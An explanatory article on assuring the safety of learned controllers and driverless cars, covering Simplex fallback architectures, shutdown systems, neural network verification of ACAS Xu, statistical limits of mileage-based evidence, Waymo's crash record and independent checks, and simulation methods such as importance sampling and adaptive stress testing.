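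In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha, who originated the principle, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity". His main real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight control software and a secondary controller that uses older, simpler control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

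In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built a small version of the architecture that balances a rod upright on the end of a motor-driven arm.

1. Sensors measure the angles of the rod and the arm, and the software calculates how fast each angle is changing.
2. A neural network uses these four numbers to choose a motor voltage.
3. The monitor uses the same four numbers to calculate an instability index.
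4. If the index is below 1, the network's voltage goes to the motor. If the index reaches 1, or the network's output is late, the simple controller takes over.
5. The network regains control only after the index has fallen below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from switching back and forth rapidly.

The condition for leaving the network in control is

xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists how far the four numbers are from perfect balance, and P is a table of constants that determines how much each deviation counts. A simplified version with two invented limits is

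(tilt / 10°)² + (tilting speed / 50° per second)² < 1

A tilt of 8° gives an index of 0.64 if the rod is at rest, which is acceptable. If the rod is also falling at 40° per second, the index is 1.28 and the monitor switches to the simple controller. When the researchers pushed the real rod, the network drove it towards instability. The simple controller took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

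The constants in P depend only on the rod, the arm and the simple controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety analysis. This is a major advantage over trying to verify each new version of a large network.

### Why switching too late fails

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its simple controller can brake at 6 m/s². Braking takes

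20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 m

It is tempting to let the complex controller drive until the gap is 33 m. But if the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 m first. It then has only 29 m in which to stop, and hits the lorry at about 7 m/s, or 15 mph. The correct condition for switching includes the delay:

gap ≤ v²/(2b) + v × delay + margin

With a margin of 3 m, the monitor should switch at about 40 m. Even this distance assumes that the complex controller holds its speed during the delay. If it might accelerate, the switching condition has to allow for the worst command it could give. Nesti and colleagues explain that a monitor should therefore check the predicted next state instead of the current one. They left out this prediction in their own system because it saved computing time and their limits were cautious, and they saw no failures from doing so.

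The condition also depends on the physical state of the machine. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop, so switching at 40 m is too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original design may not work after a physical failure, because the machine no longer responds as the analysis assumed. Adhikary and Dey (2026) add in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not set a deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Without a deadline, a controller could return a car to its lane too late to avoid an oncoming lorry.

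Switching too early is safer but leaves the complex controller unused when it could still operate safely. If engineers assume a wet road all year, the simple controller will take over whenever the gap falls below about 74 m, even on a dry day. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by analysing several backup controllers in advance for different conditions. The monitor then combines the results that apply to the current conditions. In their experiments, which included a real wheeled robot steered by a learned controller, the method kept the robot safe, and the monitor's decisions took under 10% of the available computing time.

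A more basic limitation is that the monitor needs accurate data on the machine's state. Sensors can measure the angle of a rod directly, but a car has to detect the lorry before it can calculate the gap. If the monitor relies on the same perception network as the complex controller, and that network misses the lorry, the monitor will treat the road as clear and never switch. Nesti and colleagues partly avoided this in a second test, with a small rover in a corridor. Its monitor received distances directly from a lidar, not through the neural network. The equivalent for a car would be a separate radar or lidar with simpler software, which would add false alarms of its own.

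### Independent shutdown systems

Chemical plants and power stations use a related design, the independent shutdown system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it stops the process when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Unlike the simple controller in Simplex, it is not designed to keep the process running.

The limit has to allow for delays, as in a car. Suppose a vessel can withstand 16 bar, a runaway reaction raises its pressure by 0.5 bar per second, and the shutdown valve takes four seconds to close. The pressure will rise by another 2 bar while the valve closes, so the system has to act by 14 bar. Designers often use a valve that closes by spring force when it loses power, so that a cut cable stops the plant instead of disabling its protection.

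A shutdown system may wait for years before anyone needs it, so a fault can remain hidden. If hidden faults occur at an average rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T, the probability that it fails when needed is roughly

λ × T / 2

If a backup develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and is tested every year, there is a 1% chance that it will not work when needed. Testing every three months reduces that chance to 0.25%. Backups in cars need similar tests, because a driverless taxi may go months without using its secondary brakes.

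Shutdown systems suit learned controllers well because the shutdown works the same way whether a formula or a neural network caused the pressure to rise. But these systems protect only against dangers that somebody has identified and can measure. Road vehicles have no single measurement, like pressure, that rises before most accidents.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Tests check a limited number of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement is true for every input in a given range, even if the range contains infinitely many.

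If a neuron outputs max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, its output is always between 1 and 4. A verification program calculates such ranges throughout the network. When a range becomes too wide to prove anything, the program splits it and tries again, which can take an enormous number of steps in a large network.

ACAS Xu, an unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, is one of the best-studied examples. Its advice came from a huge table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Researchers commonly test their methods on ten safety properties of these networks, according to *UR4NNV* (2024). One property requires the system to recommend a turn if another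 aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of possible inputs. In 125 of them, the proof ruled out every wrong recommendation, and in the other 52 it ruled out only particular ones. But the proofs cover one recommendation at a time, so they do not show that a series of recommendations keeps two aircraft apart.

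Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an early version of this collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft was safe. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to find out whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to make the number of cases finite. They also assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, and the unmanned aircraft followed each recommendation immediately.

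Even so, the search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounter with the original networks confirmed it. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version was safe if the unmanned aircraft flew between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph). The original version had a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

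A correct proof about the network would not protect the aircraft from a false sensor reading. If a sensor reports another aircraft ten miles away when it is one mile away, the network may give the right recommendation for ten miles. Similarly, a proof that MCAS always lowers the nose when the measured angle of attack is too high would have held for both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed.

A proved property can also be too weak to ensure safety. The property about an aircraft directly ahead requires a turn but does not specify its direction, so a network could satisfy it by turning into the other aircraft's path. Properties for cameras are difficult even to write, because nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers often prove something narrower, such as that slightly changing the brightness of a particular image does not change the network's answer. Such a proof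 is useful against small disturbances, but it shows almost nothing about how the network would handle a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

### Where can the machine stop?

After a monitor detects a problem, the machine needs somewhere safe to go. Its options depend more on physics than on software.

| Machine | Usual safe state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Stopped, with its brakes on | It may drop a load or keep a person trapped |
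| Car | Parked off the road | It may have to stop in a live lane first |
| Airliner | Flying steadily, then landing | The backup may have to work for hours |

A robot arm can usually stop within a second, so the main harm from a false alarm is lost production time. An arm moving at full speed may stop sooner if its motors brake it before the power is cut than if the power is cut at once. A vertical joint also needs a mechanical brake to keep it from falling when the power is off.

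A car can stop almost as easily, but *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, and one driver in 100,000 fails to notice a stationary car in time. In 20 minutes, 333 vehicles arrive, so the probability of a crash is about 1 in 300. If the damaged car could reach the hard shoulder with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, moving would be the better choice. Moving could be much worse than stopping if the car had a steering fault that might send it into the next lane.

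The car therefore has to assess its surroundings before choosing where to stop, which is hard if its perception has just failed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it ends safely. Cruise's taxi was in a fairly safe position before it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Many of the Waymo taxis that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco were in little danger, but some blocked emergency vehicles. The definition of a safe state should therefore include the safety of people outside the car, as well as that of the car and its passengers.

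An airliner has to keep flying, so it needs backups that can work for a long time. Suppose a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours. A car that needs it for 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of losing it. An airliner three hours from the nearest airport has a 1 in 3,300 chance. This is one reason airliners carry several flight control computers. It is also why handing control to the pilots, as the autopilot did on Air France 447, is only the first step towards safety. Close to the runway, an aircraft whose landing system fails can often climb away and try again, if it has enough fuel and a pilot or another onboard system can still fly it.

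## How many miles of driving would show that a self-driving car is safe?

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. A self-driving car twice as deadly would still have an 80% chance of driving ten million miles without killing anyone, so a record of that length with no deaths is very weak evidence of safety. A few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates with those of human drivers, but comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions, and showing a small improvement in them takes billions. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused. Even over that distance, the taxis will not have encountered every rare condition.

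### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a car has a small probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the record has to be so long that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting exp(−pn) to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

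*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By this calculation, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is probably no deadlier than human drivers. A car five times as safe as a human driver would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. Meeting the same standard would take 435 million miles in total if there were one death, and 578 million if there were two.

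Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for injuries and crashes, and for more demanding claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than humans, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

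The second row follows from how random counts vary. If a fleet has x fatal crashes, the uncertainty in its rate is about 1.96/√x, so reducing the uncertainty to 20% takes 96 fatal crashes, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5% better than humans, that would take 215 billion miles.

The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that matched the 1994 rate would have had nearly 60% more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013.

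All these distances apply only if the software stays the same. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it would need well over a year to drive 275 million miles on a single version. Strictly, each update restarts the count. The old version's miles are still some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on how similar the two are, and nobody has a good way to measure that similarity for a retrained neural network.

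The calculation also holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, so a clean safety record in Phoenix is weak evidence that the car will be safe in Boston in January.

### The earlier argument about aircraft software

Butler and Finelli had already worked through this problem for aircraft, where the targets are much stricter, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

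Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they fix bugs, instead of waiting for the last rare failure. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

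Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures should lead an observer to expect. For someone with no other knowledge of the system, the probability that it runs for a further time t after running for t₀ without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A car that has driven a given distance without a fatal crash has a 50% chance of driving the same distance again without one. After 100 million miles, for example, it has an even chance of driving another 100 million without a fatal crash. For a 95% chance of driving the next 10 million miles without one, it would need to have already driven 190 million without one.

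Repairs make safety harder to demonstrate because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The gains from testing also shrink, because common faults appear early, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold made failures only 3.6 times as rare.

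Neither paper's argument depends on how the software works, so both apply equally to hand-written code and neural networks. Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation allows for a single kind of catastrophic failure. A large fleet of taxis can just about drive enough miles to demonstrate the human rate, but no test programme can run long enough to demonstrate the aviation rate. The taxis drive most of those miles while carrying passengers, so the company gets much of the statistical evidence after it has decided that the car is safe enough to release.

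### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts only miles without a human driver in the car, which totaled 271.3 million through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's published rates and percentages imply the approximate counts below. The ranges treat crashes as independent random events and the human figure as exact.

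| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The figure for serious injuries is less reliable than the others because it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

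Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, usually with the taxi in front. Waymo had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had, whereas at intersections it had 15 injury crashes compared with 404 for human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded IIHS, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into a human-driven car, which is evidence against the idea that the taxis provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

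Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but at least two have involved its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another car then struck and killed the rider.

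Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range of 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate of 1.09 falls within that range, though the comparison is imperfect because the national rate covers motorways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. It argues that its cars avoid some of the main causes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also argues that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but simulated crashes are weaker evidence than real ones.

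### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and then makes several adjustments.

The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. This adjustment slightly favours Waymo. Without it, human drivers would have about 700 expected injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or for crashes that deploy airbags, which may make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

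Streets within a city also differ. Suppose drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and people do half their driving in each. The city's average is three. If a taxi does 80% of its miles downtown, the fair comparison is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive in this way, using small map squares instead of two districts.

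It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human figure has to count both cars. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo with the lower number would make its crash rate, relative to human drivers, look 1.7 times as high as it is.

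The result still depends heavily on one city. Waymo's rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 injury crashes per million miles in every city, but the benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would affect the result more than an error in any other city's. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would still be large, at 73%.

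*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that whether a comparison of crashes per mile is valid depends on how researchers construct the benchmark, and on where and in what conditions the cars drove.

### Independent checks

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo's own staff or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Peer reviewers rarely check raw data, but the crash reports behind the figures go to NHTSA, which can act against a company that fails to report crashes.

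In July 2026, IIHS published the most useful outside check of Waymo's crash rate. Its researchers read the federal reports on crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. With only 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

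IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The agreement is some evidence that Waymo's calculations are right, but weaker evidence that the raw data are accurate, because IIHS had to rely on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

The two analyses agree less well city by city. The gap is largest in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. According to Collision Repair Mag, IIHS had only about 555,000 Waymo miles to examine there, too few for a reliable rate.

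Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest in any of its five areas, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. The two analyses measure different outcomes, so both results could be right. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers would look safer than they are.

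The written crash descriptions are weak evidence for outside researchers because the operators write them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the same federal reports and checked its answers against the reports' tick-box fields. The damage recorded in those fields showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions alone. In 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag, the description never mentioned the airbag, so the model classified the crash as one that would not need a police report.

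Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because they depend partly on who was at fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study, but Waymo collaborated on it. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on how often claims occur, what causes them and what repairs cost.

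### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Waymo's benchmark includes cars without modern safety equipment and drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver in a new car might reasonably want a stricter comparison. Waymo answers that comparing its taxis with the average shows how they change the safety of existing roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

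The average driver is a sensible benchmark for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis. For a passenger choosing between a taxi and their own driving, this benchmark is too generous to the taxis, though probably not by enough to reverse the result. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. In the insurance study, comparing the taxis only with newer cars lowered the reductions in claims to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

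Crashes of driverless taxis injure people less often partly because the taxis are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared, 14% of those with an empty driverless car caused an injury, against 44% of those with passengers aboard and 66% of those with human drivers. The empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

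Empty taxis explain much less of the difference in injury crashes per mile. If filling every taxi raised Waymo's injuries by the proportion Jang's figures imply, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also makes the strong argument that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

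### Limited places, changing software and blocked roads

Waymo's five areas have little snow. Waymo responds that the human drivers in its benchmark drove in the same areas and so met much the same weather. That makes the comparison fairer within those areas, but it provides no evidence about driving in Minneapolis in winter. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and it cannot adjust for the time of day, although Waymo acknowledges that crashes are generally more frequent late at night.

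Waymo's taxis and human drivers may also drive at different speeds. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the IIHS study, states that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The taxis may use slow streets more, which would bias the comparison in their favor, or they may crash less on fast ones. Mileage by speed limit would distinguish these explanations.

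Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. This is true of crashes with serious injuries, but less true of other injury crashes. In a week of four million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo usually has about three, so an update that made the taxis as dangerous as human drivers would show up quickly. A doubling of Waymo's usual rate would take about a month to detect.

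The totals suggest that safety has not declined overall. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 170 million miles and the same reduction after 271 million. The last 101 million miles are more than a third of the total, so the newer versions cannot be much worse on average. But an update can still introduce a fault in one rare situation, as the school bus recall showed, without changing the injury rate.

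Crash data also leave out harm that a self-driving car causes without being in a collision itself. In response to concerns about its stopped cars, Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one. They do not include an ambulance that arrives late because a taxi blocked the road, or a crash that a taxi causes between two other vehicles without being touched. Waymo excludes such crashes because police records do not count untouched vehicles with human drivers either. This makes the comparison fair but leaves the harm uncounted for both. Cities would need separate records of how long taxis block roads and whom they delay.

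### What about Tesla and other companies?

No other American operator has published enough mileage data for a similar comparison. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Ten crashes would amount to more than twice the human rate over one million miles, but only about a quarter of it over ten million.

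Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Over that distance, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would be expected to have 1.4 injury crashes. Even if Tesla's cars had had none, the zero-failure formula would show only that their injury-crash rate was below 7.9 per million miles, about twice the benchmark. Tesla's supervised system has driven billions of miles, but its drivers prevent an unknown number of crashes, so those miles do not show how the software would perform alone.

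Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison can show where self-driving cars have different weaknesses from people, but not how often they crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

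Operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is minor. Treating towing as a sign of a severe crash therefore overstates the severity of minor collisions. Most of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison involve Waymo, so the results provide little evidence about the smaller companies.

### What 271 million miles leave unseen

A low crash rate does not require a car to have met every danger. Imagine 1,000 different hazards, each of which occurs on average once per 100 million miles. The number that a fleet has still not met after N miles is about

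1,000 × exp(−N / 100 million)

After 271 million miles, this is 66. If each hazard occurs once per billion miles instead, 762 remain.

| Miles driven | Unseen, if each occurs once per 100 million miles | Unseen, if each occurs once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 607 | 951 |
| 271 million | 66 | 762 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 368 |
| 5 billion | 0 | 7 |

Each hazard is rare, but there are so many that a fleet would often meet new ones. If 762 hazards of the rarer kind were still unseen, a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet about three of them every week.

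Many of those first encounters would end well, because a car can respond correctly to something new. But one good response is weak evidence that the next will also be good. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected probability of success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only two-thirds after one success.

A fleet could therefore have a very low average death rate and still have an undetected deadly fault. Suppose a car always kills someone in a situation that arises once per billion miles. This adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate, and a fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering the situation. At Waymo's current mileage, it would arise about once every five years. If every car in the United States ran the same software, the fault would cause about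 3,000 deaths a year, because Americans drive roughly three trillion miles annually. The software might still prevent many more deaths than it caused, but a developer would want to find the fault while the fleet was small.

The formula also assumes that hazards are spread evenly over the miles, so it underestimates the miles needed. No amount of driving in Los Angeles will include a snow-covered street. A blackout may produce thousands of encounters with dark traffic lights in one evening, but they all come from the same event and are weak evidence about the next blackout. Developers therefore have to drive where such conditions are common or recreate them on test tracks and in simulation.

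## Can simulation and planned tests cover the rare cases?

Developers can simulate a dangerous encounter thousands of times without hurting anyone or waiting for one to happen. This reveals many rare failures, and statistical methods can turn the results into an estimated crash rate. But the estimate includes only events the simulator can produce, and simulated cars sometimes pass tests that real ones fail.

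### What test coverage measures

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that has been tested. For a physical machine, this figure depends on which factors the engineers list. Suppose a team describes each test by weather, lighting and type of road, with five values for each, and runs all 125 combinations, for 100% coverage. If a colleague adds a fourth factor with five values, such as what might be hiding a pedestrian, the same tests cover at most 20% of the 625 combinations, even though the car is as safe as before.

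Ten factors with five values each have 9,765,625 combinations, far too many to test on a track. Engineers can instead test every pair of values together at least once. There are 1,125 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough. *Combinatorial Testing* gives a figure of 45 tests for 20 factors with five values each, and ten factors cannot need more.

A smaller example shows what this method, called pairwise testing, can miss.

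| Test | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Clear |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Roadworks |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Roadworks |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Clear |

These four tests include rain at night, rain at roadworks, and roadworks at night, but none combines all three conditions, so a car that fails only at roadworks on a rainy night would pass every test. In the ten-factor example, 45 tests can cover at most 36% of the 15,000 possible combinations of three values.

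Failures that need many conditions at once seem to be uncommon in conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has found a failure involving more than six. NIST therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it accepts that they may miss some defects. Covering every six-way combination of the ten factors would take at least 15,625 tests, which is feasible in simulation.

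This rule probably does not apply to neural networks. In NIST's example, a program fails when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", a condition with two clear factors. A camera network receives a million pixels, and nobody can list the few factors that would make it miss a pedestrian. Even in conventional software, the testers' list of factors may omit the one that matters. A test table with only the values "spike" and "no spike" could have missed the fault on Qantas 72, which needed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

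Engineers cannot choose the weather when they test on public roads. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues measure which combinations of conditions an existing set of tests already covers. A developer could apply this method to driving records and then recreate the missing combinations on a track or in simulation.

### How importance sampling works

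Coverage does not account for how often each situation occurs, so it cannot give a crash rate. Importance sampling can give one by making dangerous events more frequent in the tests and then correcting for the change.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those encounters and at no other time. The car would then crash once per million trips on average, and a simulation of 10,000 ordinary trips would have only about a 1% chance of including a crash.

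The tester now makes the other driver cut in on half of all trips. In 10,000 trips, this gives 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce the same 50 crashes. In general, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

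Here n is the number of simulated trips, and crashᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that trip in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

The formula works only if every possible crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Suppose a load also falls off a lorry once in a million trips, and the car always hits it. The true rate is then two crashes per million trips, but if the simulator leaves out falling loads, its estimate will settle closer to one the longer it runs.

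The tester also has to know P, and people's rarest manoeuvres are the hardest to count. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring what share of possible scenarios is dangerous, regardless of how likely each is. This needs less traffic data, but it gives a manoeuvre that happens once a century the same weight as one that happens daily.

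### Searching for the likeliest failures

A developer who wants to fix faults may care more about which failures are likely than about the overall rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for them. A learning program controls the chance events in a simulator and tries to cause a failure, and it gets a better score if the events leading to the failure are more probable:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …

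For example, three events that each have a probability of one in ten have a combined probability of one in 1,000. If they cause a collision, the program ranks them above a single event with a probability of one in 100,000.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the validation team for ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, used this method on prototypes. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The team gave its results to the developers, who were still working on the system.

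The team also compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. A car company could check for regressions the same way, by searching for encounters that its old software handles and its new software does not. Finding none would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have missed them.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around a car under test. The other vehicles usually drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and the importance-sampling weights correct for this afterwards.

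Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the team needed an average of 91,000 short drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Ordinary simulated traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The corrected rates for different types of crash also matched those from ordinary simulated traffic. The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. These trials reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million.

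These results are strong evidence that the method can find a simulator's crash rate quickly, but weaker evidence about the crash rate on real roads, because the simulated traffic may not be realistic. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

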